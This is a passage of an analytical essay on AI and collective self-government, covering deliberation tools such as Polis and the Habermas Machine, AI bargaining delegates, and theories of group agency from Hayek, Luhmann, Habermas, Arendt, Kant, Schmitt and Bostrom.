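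In *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, Palomo Hernández makes a deeper criticism of the Habermas Machine. Participants write and rank alone, so they never have to defend a view to someone who disagrees. The designers and an AI model also chose the questions. Above all, the process must end in an agreed statement, whereas for Habermas people need only be open to agreement and may legitimately fail to reach it. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports a similar objection from Volpe, who thinks optimising for consensus may conflict with the purpose of deliberation.

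Some of this is easy to fix. Participants could choose the questions, as Palomo Hernández acknowledges, and a statement can record that a group agrees on one point and disagrees on another. The lack of argument between participants is harder to fix, because private participation also protects shy people from social pressure. The machine may work best as a drafting tool for a group whose members also argue in person and then vote.

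### Making public input usable

Public bodies have mostly adopted simpler tools than the Habermas Machine. Vietnam Investment Review's *Policy brief analyses 50 global AI citizen participation initiatives* (2026) presents a study of 50 initiatives in 22 countries by the OECD and the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation. The most common uses of AI were making sense of comments, answering questions and translating. In Cambridge, UK, an AI tool roughly halved the time needed to analyse responses to a consultation.

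On Polis, one of the best-known platforms, participants submit short statements and vote on other people's. The software then groups people who vote alike and searches for statements that appeal to several groups.

Multiplying a proposal's levels of support in different groups, which is close to how Polis ranks statements, can give a different result from an ordinary poll. Suppose a group of 80 people all support one proposal and a group of 20 all reject it, so it has 80% support overall. A second proposal has 70% support in each group. A poll would favour the first proposal, but multiplying favours the second, which scores 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 while the first scores 1 × 0 = 0.

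More than 18,000 people used Polis in a Finnish consultation in 2024, but Taiwan provides better evidence that Polis can influence policy. Its government used Polis in 2015 while deciding how to regulate Uber, and the rules it later adopted followed several points that participants had agreed on. Polis thus helps people find positions that a coherent policy could build on, but a government still has to make the policy.

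The public has also helped write rules for an AI model. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, used Polis to ask about 1,000 Americans which principles an AI system should follow. Participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast more than 38,000 votes. About half of the resulting list overlapped with Anthropic's own. Researchers trained an experimental model on the public's list and found that it performed about as well as one trained on the company's list and showed less social bias. Anthropic later added one principle from the exercise, on respect for people with disabilities, to the rules for its Claude 3 models.

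Those tests measured the model's abilities and biases, not the public's power over it. The number of principles adopted is a better measure of how much control people had over its aims, and that number was low. Anthropic organised the exercise, decided which statements to use and chose what to keep.

### Consultation without power

California has gone further than most governments in linking online discussion to policy. After the Los Angeles fires of 2025, more than 900 affected people used a state platform called Engaged California. They wrote over 1,300 comments, compared 19 policy options and sent an action plan to state and local governments. *Can California's new online platform help rebuild democracy?* (2026), a Los Angeles Times opinion piece from the programme's side, claims that the plan is now shaping decisions on burying power lines, fire-resistant building standards and faster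 permits. Officials might have taken these measures after a disaster anyway, so measuring the residents' influence would require comparing the measures with what officials had already planned.

Most organisers report how many people took part. According to PYMNTS's *Google Helps Local Governments Communicate Via AI* (2026), Google's tool helped the city of Bowling Green, Kentucky, collect input from 8,000 residents for a 25-year growth plan. That number measures participation, and it would be the same whether or not the council did what residents asked.

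Consultation gives people power when someone has to act on the result. Ireland's citizens' assembly recommended in 2017 that the country liberalise its abortion law, and in 2018 the government put the question to a referendum, which passed. The assembly had 99 ordinary members and worked without AI, but its recommendation led to a vote that bound the state. A council could make a smaller commitment, such as promising to vote in public on the five proposals with the most support across groups.

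Reboot Democracy's *Democracy's Compression Problem* argues that such a system should summarize what people said faithfully and preserve their disagreements. People should be able to trace a conclusion back to the original comments and contest it, and there should be a clear connection between the input and a decision. Weinberg (2026), writing for the Carnegie Endowment, thinks AI could extend serious discussion from dozens of people to tens of thousands, but warns that democratic institutions do not yet have the capacity to govern it. Making comments easier to analyze could even make consultation less meaningful if officials cite a large number of them to justify a choice they have already made.

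### Strengthening communities

People can act together more easily when they trust one another and know where they agree. *Prosocial Media* (Weyl, Thorburn and colleagues, 2025) proposes redesigning social media to build that trust and show people where they agree. It starts from the idea that people need common knowledge as well as shared opinions, meaning that they know a view is widespread and know that others know it too. If everyone in a town privately supports a new school but believes the neighbours oppose it, few will campaign for it.

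The proposed platform would label a post with the communities that widely accept it and those it divides. It would promote posts that bridge the divisions within a community, and give each side a fair share of attention. Communities and individuals could pay subscriptions to give more weight to the content they value, which would reduce the platform's dependence on advertising but let rich communities buy attention. Weyl and colleagues suggest subsidies for poorer and newer communities, though someone would have to decide who qualifies.

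The proposal describes a design but reports no test of it. If it worked, it would mainly help groups become more coherent and make campaigns easier to start. It could also strengthen communities that want to dominate others, since bridging a group's internal divisions may make it a more effective opponent of other groups.

In a trial in the London borough of Camden, more than 1,200 residents answered a question about social care, and 41 of them, selected at random to reflect the population, then discussed it in three online sessions. Demos' *Keeping the human in the (Waves) loop* reports that participants bonded with one another, but that starting with video was crucial because it helped them relate to each other in the audio-only discussions that followed. Several would have preferred to keep seeing each other throughout. These are an organiser's impressions, but they suggest that a tool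 that removes all contact between citizens may keep them from forming bonds that would later help them carry out a decision.

### Bargaining through AI delegates

People who disagree can sometimes still make a deal that leaves each of them better off. The economist Ronald Coase argued that the cost of bargaining often prevents such deals. The Foundation for American Innovation's *AI and Leviathan* (2023), a series of essays on AI and the state, applies his idea to government. People affected by pollution could in principle negotiate with the polluters, but there are so many of them that a tax is cheaper. AI delegates that bargain for their users could make negotiation the cheaper option.

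A hypothetical factory would gain £10,000 a year by running at night. Each of 100 nearby households would lose £60 worth of sleep to the noise, or £6,000 in total, and local law gives every household a veto. A deal would create £4,000 of value. But if meetings and lawyers cost £50 per household, bargaining would cost £5,000, so the factory's owner would not try to negotiate.

If AI delegates cut the cost of bargaining to £2 per household, bargaining costs £200 in total and the deal is worth £3,800 after that cost. The factory could pay each household £79, which would leave each household £19 better off and the factory £1,900 better off after it has paid for the bargaining.

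This result depends on the delegates being equally good. If the factory's delegate is much better, it may discover that households would accept anything above £60, and offer them £61. The deal still goes ahead, but the factory takes 97% of the gain. If households exaggerate their losses, there may be no deal at all. The factory can afford at most £98 per household, which is too little if they all claim to lose £110.

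| Situation | Factory's gain | Each household's gain |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining costs £50 per household | £0 | £0 |
| AI delegates of equal skill | £1,900 | £19 |
| Factory has the better delegate | £3,700 | £1 |
| Every household claims to lose £110 | −£200 | £0 |

A poor delegate can also lead its user into a harmful deal. Suppose the factory would gain only £5,000 from running at night, less than the £6,000 the noise would cost the households, so no deal should happen. If the households' delegates wrongly estimate the loss at £40 per household and accept £45 each, the factory gains £300 and every household loses £15.

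Exaggeration is hard to prevent because households can profit from it. If 99 households honestly ask for £60 each, the last one can demand up to £3,860 before the factory would do better to abandon the deal. A mediator could remove the incentive to exaggerate by paying every household the most it could have obtained that way, but this would cost £386,000 for a deal worth £3,800. A cheaper solution is to let a two-thirds majority of households bind the rest, or to have a court set the compensation. Either would end the vetoes but would also bring back the public authority that bargaining was supposed to replace.

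### How well delegates represent people

*Habermolt* provides evidence of how well AI delegates can speak for people. Each agent interviews its user, stores what it learns and then joins discussions on its own. Low and colleagues measured how similar the opinions in each discussion were, on a scale where 1 means identical in meaning. Opinions that agents wrote on their own averaged 0.745, while those written after an interview on the topic averaged 0.649. In one discussion, 36 of 54 agents began with the same phrase. Agents from outside the site, which probably used a wider range of models, wrote opinions that were no more varied. The comparison includes only 33 opinions written after interviews, but it suggests that delegates partly express their model's usual opinion instead of their user's.

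Users could correct their agents at any time, and a weekly email showed them an action to review. But only 8 of the 91 users with agents hosted on the site ever revised an opinion. The others may have been satisfied or may not have looked. This is the most direct measurement in these studies of how much people control their agents' aims, and it shows that a right to correct an agent gives people little control if they don't use it.

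Delegates may also agree too easily. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) had AI agents stand in for the members of 100 human groups. The human groups reached full consensus 24% of the time, and the agents reached it much more often. Part of the difference may be because 20.1% of the people took no active part, compared with only 0.2% of the agents. Among people who did take part, the rate of full consensus was between 52% and 57%. The study measured agreement and accuracy on a reasoning task, so it is relevant to coherence but provides little evidence about bargaining. Still, a delegate that agreed as quickly over money would be a poor choice for the households.

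### Who else can bargain cheaply

Firms and factions can use the same delegates. A hundred landlords who each own a few flats might find it too much trouble to agree on higher rents, but AI delegates could arrange it in an afternoon. The law may forbid such an agreement, but regulators would have to detect it before they could act. Easier bargaining can also leave out the people an agreement harms. The factory and its neighbours might agree to send the night lorries through the next village, which has no delegate in the negotiation.

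A fall in the cost of organising should still help large groups most when each member has little at stake, because these groups usually cannot afford to organise now. Small groups with a lot at stake, such as the five largest firms in an industry, already can. AI delegates make a deal between the factory and its 100 neighbours possible by cutting £4,800 from the cost of negotiating it, while two firms that share a lawyer would save almost nothing. But this advantage depends on ordinary people having delegates nearly as good as the firms' delegates.

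*AI and Leviathan*, an essay from the Foundation for American Innovation, includes an openly speculative scenario, running to 2045, in which private bargaining spreads faster than governments adapt. Companies and gated communities take over security, arbitration and product safety, and public agencies can no longer keep track. The essay cites New York, where taxis' share of trips fell from about 90% to about 10% in five years as ride-hailing apps grew, and control of the market's rules passed from a public commission to competing companies. Passengers gained convenience but could not vote on the companies' rules. In the scenario, many private groups have plenty of capacity to act, but society as a whole has little ability to set a common direction.

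Bargaining also takes people's existing rights as given. The households could ask for money only because the law let them veto the noise. If the council had instead given the factory a right to run at night, the factory would have done so, and each household would have lost £60 worth of sleep. Together, the households could have offered the factory at most £6,000 to stop, less than the £10,000 it would have given up. Even perfect delegates could not have got the households a better result unless the council changed the law.

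## The objection that society has no deciding centre

Humanity has no government, and some theorists argue that even a single country has no body that decides for society as a whole. If they are right, humanity has never been able to act as one agent, so AI cannot destroy that ability.

Theorists with very different views of society conclude that it has no deciding centre. Some see only individuals, while others see knowledge scattered among millions of people, separate systems of communication, or a public debate that nobody directs.

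### Only persons act

Individualists argue that acting requires an intention, that an intention requires a mind, and that only individual persons have minds. On this view, when people say that a state has invaded its neighbour or that a company has lied, the group's name is shorthand for the persons who did it.

The view also has a moral basis. After the Second World War, some commentators held the German people as a whole responsible for the atrocities. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* recounts that the philosopher Lewis argued at the time that respect for individuals means accepting that only individuals act and are responsible for what they do.

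*The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals* (Spiegel 2026) bases individualism on the psychologist Michael Tomasello's research into the evolution of cooperation. Chimpanzees that hunt monkeys together coordinate their positions, but each wants the prey for itself. Early humans learned to share a goal and divide the roles. Much later, humans learned to follow common norms in groups too large for everyone to know each other. Spiegel calls this synchronisation. In her view, when Russia wages war, many individuals are synchronising their behaviour, and there is no further agent called Russia.

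Spiegel thinks List and Pettit wrongly infer that a group is an agent because it is convenient to describe it as one. It is often simpler to describe a group this way, just as it is simpler to describe a gas by its temperature than by the motion of every particle. But physicists can reduce the temperature to the motion of the particles. When majority votes contradict one another, List and Pettit conclude that the group must develop a mind of its own. Spiegel replies that one could just as well say the members have failed to form a common view, or that they have relaxed their rules and accepted the result. She also does not think that punishing a company proves it is an agent. Facebook's fine of about five billion dollars for violating users' privacy may have hurt employees and investors who knew nothing about the violations.

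The comparison with gases does not quite support her conclusion, because something can be reducible to smaller parts and still be real. Pressure, for example, is only the motion of molecules, but it can burst a tank.

Moen (2019), in *Redundant Group Agency*, avoids this difficulty by using a test that List and Pettit accept: whether treating a group as an agent helps us explain and predict what it does. He argues that it often does not, because members have reasons to lie. Suppose the three-member company board votes on the premises. B thinks the AI system is dangerous but a pause would be useless, and cares most about preventing one, so B can vote that the system is harmless. The board then concludes by two votes to one that the system is harmless, and carries on, although two of its three members think it is dangerous. An observer can explain this result by knowing what B wants, but not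 by treating the board as an agent that forms beliefs from the evidence.

The simulation of five polluting countries fits Moen's argument. Treating each country as an agent worked well under two voting rules, and citizens had nothing to gain by lying under either rule.

Pettit had already answered critics of this general kind in *Group Agents Are Not Expressive, Pragmatic or Theoretical Fictions* (2014). Some critics treat group agency as a metaphor, but Pettit holds that certain groups really do form judgments and act on them. Others think the agency belongs to particular people, such as a spokesperson or a majority, but a board that votes on premises can reach a conclusion that most of its members reject. Still others think social science could do without group agents. Pettit and List reply that an observer who looks only at individuals will miss patterns in what the group does.

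This reply is convincing for an organisation whose members mostly vote as they think, but less so for a board with a member like B. One could say that people also give reasons that are not their real ones, yet are still agents. Moen answers that a person, unlike a board, does not consist of several agents with aims of their own. He returned to the question of whether group agency is just a fiction in *Groups as fictional agents* (2023).

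Whether this objection succeeds makes little difference in the case of humanity as a whole. Pettit counts states as group agents, but humanity lacks the general decision procedure that his theory requires, and Ord himself concedes that humanity is not a coherent agent. Both sides can therefore agree that there is currently no humanity-wide agent for AI to threaten.

The implications of individualism for organisations with AI members have to be inferred. If AI systems replaced all ten of the housing agency's staff, the agency would still approve homes and reject complaints. An individualist could count the AI systems as agents, but would then have to give up the claim that only persons act. Otherwise, the individualist would have to say that nobody is acting when the agency turns a tenant away. That position is consistent, but it implies that more and more of what happens to people would be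 nobody's doing.

Spiegel also holds that the members of any group must at least agree that they want to belong to it. A human inspector who disliked what the agency had become could resign, whereas an AI inspector is there because someone installed it. An individualist can therefore stop describing humanity as an agent and still ask how many persons' intentions shape what organisations do.

### Knowledge that no single mind holds

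Friedrich Hayek's argument does not depend on what groups are. It concerns what anyone in charge of an economy could know. Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, reasons as follows:

1. To use resources well, people need to know about particular times and places, such as which machine is idle or which ship is sailing half empty.
2. Millions of people each hold a little of this knowledge. It changes daily, and much of it cannot enter into statistics.
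3. No central board could therefore gather it all in time to act on it.
4. The person on the spot has the local knowledge but also needs to know how scarce other things have become, and prices convey this.
5. An economy can therefore adjust to change in a fairly orderly way without anyone directing it.

Hayek's example is tin. If a mine closes or someone finds a new use for the metal, the price rises and tens of thousands of users economise, although hardly any of them know why. Others then buy substitutes, and the prices of those rise too. "The whole acts as one market", he writes, though none of its members surveys the whole field.

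Hayek argued against a single plan for the whole economy, not against planning itself. In his view everyone plans, and the dispute is about who should do it. His argument also leaves room for limited common aims. The World Health Assembly could decide to eradicate smallpox without knowing where every patient was, and health workers who knew the villages found the patients.

AI could weaken the second and third steps of Hayek's argument. In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) ask who would control a business if AI could do all the mental work people do. Their model has a headquarters and two local managers, who might each run a café in a chain. Each manager can put effort into learning what the neighbourhood likes, and does more of this when the reward is greater. The three parties divide the proceeds by the Shapley value, a rule that pays each party the average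 of what it would add across every order in which the parties could have joined the business.

Let *v* be what a little more of a manager's effort adds when the manager works with headquarters on one café. If headquarters owns both cafés and coordinates them, the effort is worth λ times as much. If the manager owns the café and works alone, it is worth only a fraction α of *v*. Apart from a term that is the same either way, the manager's reward for the extra effort is

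- λ*v*/6 if headquarters owns the cafés, and
- *v*/6 + α*v*/2 if the manager does.

The first is larger if λ > 1 + 3α. Headquarters always has more reason to invest when it owns the cafés, so this condition is enough to make central ownership better overall. If a manager alone could achieve a fifth of *v*, coordination would have to make effort more than 1.6 times as valuable.

Suppose, as Hayek did, that managers cannot pass on what they know. A second café is useless to headquarters without the second manager's knowledge, so λ disappears from the comparison and local ownership is always better. λ matters again if AI can turn the managers' knowledge into data that headquarters can own.

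AI can also help headquarters cope with more information. If there are *N* cafés and headquarters can keep track of only *K* of them, the condition becomes

λ > (*N*/*K*) × (1 + α(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1)).

With 100 cafés and α still at a fifth, coordination must make effort about six times as valuable if headquarters can follow 20 cafés, but only 1.2 times as valuable if it can follow all 100.

Companies were already centralising local decisions with much simpler software. In the 1980s the biscuit chain Mrs. Fields used it to tell each shop when to mix dough, which varieties to bake and when to hand out free samples. Its co-founder said that managers were there to carry out the plan, not to make one. The example shows that a headquarters can take over some local decisions, but only within one company, which still bought its flour and butter at market prices.

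Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, replies that knowledge could also flow the other way, from headquarters to local operators. In many chains, local staff follow a manual, while headquarters has the hard-won skills in marketing and supply. A café owner who got those skills from an AI system might leave the chain. Goldfarb also doubts that a model of one organisation supports sweeping conclusions about Hayek and command economies. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that some forces favour local decisions, including rare situations with little data and laws that require a human decision-maker, but they expect these forces to matter less as AI improves.

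Khaleej Times' *Would AI-enabled communism work?* points out that even an all-powerful language model might not be able to handle the kind of knowledge Hayek had in mind. It also raises the question of whether markets will still use knowledge in a decentralised way if a few very large companies control the technology. Such concentration is a more immediate problem for Hayek's account than a planning board, because a few companies could centralise much of the economy's information without anyone deciding that they should.

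### Whose wants prices express

Hayek assumed that the economy serves people's purposes, "ends whose relative importance only these individuals know". If AI systems do much of the buying, prices could still coordinate the economy but reflect people's wants less and less. This is an inference from Hayek's argument, and the following figures are invented.

Suppose the world produces 1,000 tonnes of tin a year, and each group of buyers spends a fixed amount on it.

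| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on tin for people's own purchases | £12 million | £12 million |
| Spending on tin by AI-run companies | £8 million | £108 million |
| Price per tonne | £20,000 | £120,000 |
| Tin for people's own purchases | 600 tonnes | 100 tonnes |

People want tin as much as before but get a sixth of the amount. The market still works, because everyone who uses tin receives the correct signal and economises, as in Hayek's example, without needing to know the reason. But the price therefore does not reveal whether the new demand comes from a million households or one automated company.

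How much influence people lose depends largely on what the companies do with the tin. If they use it to make things that people buy, their demand indirectly reflects people's demand, and the loss is smaller than the table shows. The same is true if many people own the companies and spend the profits. More mining would also lower the price. But people's wants would count for less if AI-run companies sold mostly to one another, or if nearly all the profits went to a few owners, especially if wages fell as they did in the hypothetical democracy.

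Hayek also valued the price system because it lets people choose their occupations and so use what they know. If an AI system copies someone's knowledge and replaces them at work, they can still shop, but they no longer contribute their knowledge to the economy through their job. Hayek's objection to planners would remain sound in such an economy, but it would not answer people who had lost their influence without any planner taking it.

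### Systems with their own codes

Niklas Luhmann's theory goes further than Hayek's, because it leaves human beings out of society altogether. Its argument has four steps:

1. Society consists of communications, not people. A communication combines a piece of information, a way of expressing it and an understanding of it. Minds think and feel, but a thought that nobody communicates is not part of society.
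2. Modern society has divided into systems with different functions, and each sorts communications by a code with two values. In law, something is legal or illegal. In the economy, someone pays or does not pay. In science, a claim is true or false, and in politics, a party is in government or in opposition.
3. Each system can respond to events only in terms of its own code.
4. No system ranks above the others, so none can speak for society as a whole or steer it.

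*Asymmetric Communication* (2026) sets out the first step. *Mind the Gap!* (2023), which applies Luhmann's theory to explaining AI decisions to people, describes the systems' codes and the lack of any hierarchy among the systems, which now operate worldwide. Scholars disagree about how many systems there are. *Ten systems* (2016) counts ten, after considering whether others such as love, morality and social work also qualify.

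In his essay *Globalization or World Society?*, Luhmann contrasts this arrangement with earlier societies. Ancient, medieval and early modern societies divided people by rank, and everyone had to accept the ranking for society to count as one. Once society was divided by function instead, it lost that source of unity. *Luhmann Reconsidered* (2009) remarks that the "whole" tends to disappear as the codes separate. But according to *Communicative Competencies and the Structuration of Expectations* (2010), a society with separate codes can handle more complexity than one in which all communication must fit into a single "self".

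Luhmann's test case in *Ecological Communication* (1986) was pollution. Suppose a chemical plant poisons a river. Scientists can establish that the chemical kills fish without making the pollution illegal, and a court can find that the plant broke the law without making clean production profitable. A minister may act if voters are angry, or may wait until after the election. Each responds to the same pollution, but nobody has the task of responding for society as a whole.

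The Montreal Protocol shows how much people can achieve even without a deciding centre. Luhmann would say that politics had disturbed the economy through the treaty's trade ban, and that the economy had reacted in its own way. But the disturbance was deliberate, and it worked. His theory gives good reason to doubt that anyone can steer society as a whole, but less reason to doubt that people can deliberately change a part of it.

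### Whether Luhmann's systems need human minds

Luhmann placed human minds outside law and the economy, but he thought that communication depends on them, so AI might still push them out. A court's ruling has to reach somebody who understands it, or no communication has taken place. He called this relation structural coupling, meaning that two systems rely on and react to each other although neither is part of the other. On this account, law needs minds much as a body needs the air outside it.

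This resembles the dependence that Kulveit and colleagues say protects people even where nobody is in control. Unlike air, which has no say in what a body does, people can refuse to cooperate, and a legal system that bewildered or enraged everyone would soon have trouble working.

Hippe (2024) explains in *Transklassische maschinelle Systeme* that Luhmann deliberately left open how computers would be coupled with communication and minds. *Asymmetric Communication* takes up the sociologist Elena Esposito's idea of artificial communication. Because Luhmann separates communication from consciousness, artificial systems can take part in communication without anyone having to show that they are conscious.

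Suppose an insurer's AI system rejects a claim, the customer's AI agent appeals, a court's AI system rules that the rejection was illegal, and the insurer's system pays. The codes of law and the economy have both been applied, and no person has understood any of it. The result is good for the customer, but we can infer that if most cases ran like this, the legal system would no longer need people to understand its rulings, and it could move far from what they find tolerable before any part of it failed.

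A follower of Luhmann could reply that understanding requires a mind, so the four machines have only processed data. This would preserve the definition of society, but the customer's money would still depend on what the machines did, even if their exchange no longer counted as part of society.

Dickel (2022), in *The cybernetic view and its limits*, observes that systems theory tends to equate social life with information processing, which allows it to treat humans and computers alike. That makes the theory useful for describing a digital society. But a sociologist who uses it may record no change when a machine takes a person's place in an exchange, so the absence of a recorded loss is not evidence that people have lost nothing.

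### Self-government through public debate

Jürgen Habermas, the philosopher after whom Google DeepMind named its AI mediator, agreed with Luhmann that modern society has no centre from which anyone could direct it. He also denied that "the people" exists as one large person with a will. But he did not think this made self-government impossible. His argument in *Between Facts and Norms* (1992) runs roughly as follows:

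1. Problems first appear in people's lives, and people talk about them in families, associations and the press.
2. Everyone shares ordinary language, so people can discuss any problem in it, whichever system caused the problem.
3. Parliaments and courts take up some of these concerns, debate them under fixed procedures and turn the results into law.
4. Law binds officials and companies, which would not respond to mere opinion.
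5. People therefore govern themselves to the extent that public debate shapes the law, even though no single subject does the governing.

Law works as a translator in this account. A complaint about dirty water does not appear in a company's accounts until a statute turns it into a fine. Habermas also judged the resulting laws by whether everyone they might affect could agree to them in a reasoned discussion.

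Habermas disagreed with Luhmann about the third and fourth steps. If each system responds only to its own code, public debate is just more background noise. Habermas's counterexamples were the environmental movement, the women's movement and the opposition to nuclear power, in which small groups outside government raised issues that parliaments eventually had to deal with. He admitted that most of the time officials and organised interests follow their routines, and that the wider public gains influence mainly when a problem becomes a crisis.

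In this account, people can control the aims of their institutions without forming a collective subject. They could lose that control, so this version of the objection is the most compatible with worries about AI. Habermas wrote the book decades before language models, so applying it to them is again an inference.

Using AI to write need not harm public debate. Someone who struggles to write to a member of parliament can dictate a complaint for an AI system to put in order, and it is still that person's complaint. Habermas's account requires someone who holds the view, can give reasons for it and might change it on hearing a better argument.

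In 2017 the United States Federal Communications Commission asked for public comments on repealing its net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from favouring some websites over others. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million of the more than 22 million comments were fake. One college student had submitted over 7 million of them with simple software. Language models make it easy to word every such comment differently, so officials can no longer find the fakes by looking for identical text.

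Fake comments do damage even if they persuade nobody, because officials have limited time to read. Suppose an agency can read 10,000 comments and receives 10,000, including fifty from people who report that a new heating system is making their families ill. Officials read all fifty. Now machines add 990,000 comments, and the agency reads a random 10,000 of the million. Each letter has a 1% chance of being read, so the chance that officials read none of the fifty is about 0.99<sup>50</sup>, or 61%, even though nobody has censored the families.

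The agency could use AI to group the comments and pick out unusual ones. This might well find the fifty letters, but the agency would then depend on the system's judgment of what is unusual and important. It could also check that each comment comes from a real person, though this would discourage people with reason to fear giving their names. Either measure would be better than reading comments at random. A small panel of citizens chosen by lot would be harder to flood than an open inbox.

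A further difficulty arises if AI systems also read the arguments. A citizen's AI agent might send an argument that a legislator's AI system summarises and answers, without either person considering it. Parliament would still pass laws and the exchanges might be well reasoned, but Habermas's case for calling this self-government depends on people being able to see the laws as the outcome of arguments they took part in. Most Habermolt users never corrected their agents, so people may not take part even when they can.

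### Losing influence where nobody is in charge

The objection does defeat the view that AI could break humanity's single will. Humanity has never had one to break or restore. Even smallpox eradication and the protection of the ozone layer were the work of separate bodies with narrow tasks.

The argument made by Kulveit and colleagues needs only many places where people affect what institutions do, such as a strike, a purchase, a vote or an official's refusal, so it does not depend on society having a deciding centre. People can lose their influence in each of these places without anyone having spoken for all of them. Because this influence is spread out, protecting it in one place does not protect it in the others. A law that guarantees tenants a hearing before a human judge does nothing for people whose wages no longer give them influence in the market, and giving people a share in the profits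 of AI companies does not ensure that officials read their letters.

Hayek mentions language as another order that grew without a designer. English has no academy that rules on it, and its speakers are not an agent. Yet they decide, through many small choices, which words survive and what they mean. Suppose machines wrote nine-tenths of what people read, and children learned their vocabulary from it. English would still have no deciding centre, but its speakers would have much less influence over how it changed.

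## The objection that humanity should not be one agent

No institution has ever made decisions for all of humanity, but people might build one that does, perhaps with AI systems to monitor and enforce its decisions. Several political thinkers argue that this would be a mistake, because a united humanity could do things to people that a divided one cannot.

### Arendt on plurality

The political theorist Hannah Arendt held that politics exists only because people differ. In *The Human Condition* (1958) she distinguishes action from labour, which keeps people alive, and from work, which produces lasting things. To act, in her sense, is to begin something new among people who may see it differently, without anyone being able to predict the outcome, so an official who merely applies a rule is not acting. Mahrdt explains that Arendt extended the philosopher Karl Jaspers's idea of communication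 between equals to public life.

In *The Origins of Totalitarianism*, Arendt argues that totalitarian rule was a new form of government, not just a modern tyranny. According to Rozenberg Quarterly's *Hannah Arendt’s Theory of Totalitarianism*, she believed that it aims to destroy people's ability to act, and that it could fully succeed only if a single movement conquered the world and all people became "One Man". Elsewhere in the book, she imagines a highly organised and mechanised humanity deciding, by a perfectly democratic majority, that it would be better off without some of its parts.

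A world authority with fair voting rules could do that. Its members would help set its aims, as in a collective subject, but the people it voted to remove would have nowhere to go. Arendt, by contrast, could escape to France and then to the United States.

Her argument is much weaker against joint decisions on a few matters. The World Health Assembly decided to eradicate smallpox without making people think alike. In an essay on Jaspers, Arendt called it a nightmare for a single power to have a monopoly of violence over the whole earth, but she thought mutual agreements might eventually lead to a worldwide federation.

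### Kant's federation of free states

Immanuel Kant made the best-known case for a federation in 1795. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* (2006) explains, he feared that a world state would be both too powerful and too weak. He thought that laws lose force as a government extends further, and that the resulting "soulless despotism" would collapse into anarchy. He preferred a federation whose members keep their independence and agree not to fight. He still regarded a world republic of free and equal individuals as the ideal, so his objection was to what a world state would become in practice.

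Scholars disagree about what Kant feared in a world state. Pauline Kleingeld argues in *Approaching Perpetual Peace* (2004) that the danger lies in creating one by force. Fang, in *Kant on the Despotic Danger of a World State*, replies that Kant thought most states began in violence and could still reform. In Fang's reading, an ordinary state can reform because its citizens follow public affairs and argue about them. Its ruler also has to leave them enough freedom for trade and industry to flourish, because a poor state would lose to its rivals. The affairs of a world state would be too remote to hold most people's interest, and its ruler would have no rivals.

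Fang's second point matters more if AI takes over most work. A king who wanted to keep up with his neighbours needed merchants and craftsmen. A world state would have no neighbours to keep up with, and AI could do the work of the merchants and craftsmen.

A federation with no power of its own avoids this danger, but it cannot settle a dispute that its members would rather fight over. Dante argued in the early fourteenth century that two equal rulers who quarrel need a third with authority over both. Thomas Hobbes saw less need for such an authority, because states already protected their subjects' livelihoods. His argument was reasonable in his time, but it is weaker now that an enemy could destroy a country in an afternoon.

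### Schmitt on acting for humanity

The German jurist Carl Schmitt distrusted anyone who claimed to act for humanity. In *The Concept of the Political* (1932), he argues that politics depends on the distinction between friend and enemy, and that humanity has no enemy on this planet. A state that claims to fight for humanity is therefore using a concept that includes everyone against its own opponent. It may also treat that opponent more brutally, because an enemy of humanity can seem less than human.

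Schmitt joined the Nazi party the following year, and the regime he served showed that a state can treat its enemies as less than human without claiming to act for humanity. But his suspicion is still useful. The *Global Times* voiced a similar suspicion when it described Amodei's call to slow AI down as a way to protect American dominance. One way to test a claim to act for humanity is to ask whether the proposed rule would bind its proposers as tightly as everyone else.

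Schmitt also asked who would hold the frightening power of a worldwide economic and technical organisation. He rejected the idea that it would run itself. AI makes that idea more tempting, but somebody would still have chosen what the system enforces.

### Bostrom's singleton

In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) gives the idea of a united humanity its most general form. A singleton can prevent any threat to its supremacy and control the major features of its territory, including taxation. Bostrom's examples include governments, such as a democratic world republic or a dictatorship, but also a superintelligent machine and a moral code that spreads because those who follow it favour one another. A singleton could also let its inhabitants live very different lives, as a liberal state does.

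The definition in an entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, requires only that humanity behave roughly like a coherent agent. Both definitions concern coherence and capacity to act, and neither requires that humans control the agent's aims, so a machine that ignored everyone's wishes could qualify as easily as a world parliament.

Bostrom argues that a singleton could solve problems that many independent powers may be unable to solve. It could stop arms races, prevent a scramble for space that would waste the resources there, and keep one country or group from using a technological lead to take almost everything. It could also change which traits and practices succeed in competition, so that competition no longer led to a terrible outcome.

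He also warns of the risk. When one state adopts a ruinous economic system, its people can emigrate, its neighbours can overtake it or intervene, and reformers can point to a better example abroad. None of these remedies would be available if the whole world made the same mistake.

### When division is safer

Whether division protects people depends on how far a mistake spreads. Suppose ten independent states each have a 10% chance of making a ruinous mistake, and a single world authority would have the same chance.

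| | Chance that ten states ruin the whole world | Chance that one authority does |
|---|---|---|
| A mistake ruins only the territory that makes it | 1 in 10 billion | 10% |
| A mistake anywhere ruins everyone | 65% | 10% |

In the first row, a tenth of the world is ruined on average, whether there is one authority or ten states. But with ten states, at least one almost always survives to take in refugees and show the others how to recover. A bad school system or tax code belongs in this row. In the second row, any one of the ten governments could destroy everyone, for example with an engineered virus. A single authority is much safer in this case, provided it is no more careless than the average state.

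The first row also holds only if the states make their mistakes independently. If all ten followed the same AI adviser, they would go wrong together 10% of the time, and division would give no protection.

### Lock-in and capture

People have often corrected moral errors because one country acted before the others. Britain passed a law in 1833 abolishing slavery in most of its empire, and Brazil abolished slavery in 1888. If a singleton had formed in 1800 and enforced the views most governments then held, abolitionists would have had no free country to work from.

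Bostrom thinks that surveillance and control of people's minds might let a singleton last forever. Assadi gives further reasons AI could keep a society's values from changing. Human values change partly because people die and their successors disagree with them. AI systems need not age, they can copy detailed records of values without error, and operators could reset a system whose goals had drifted.

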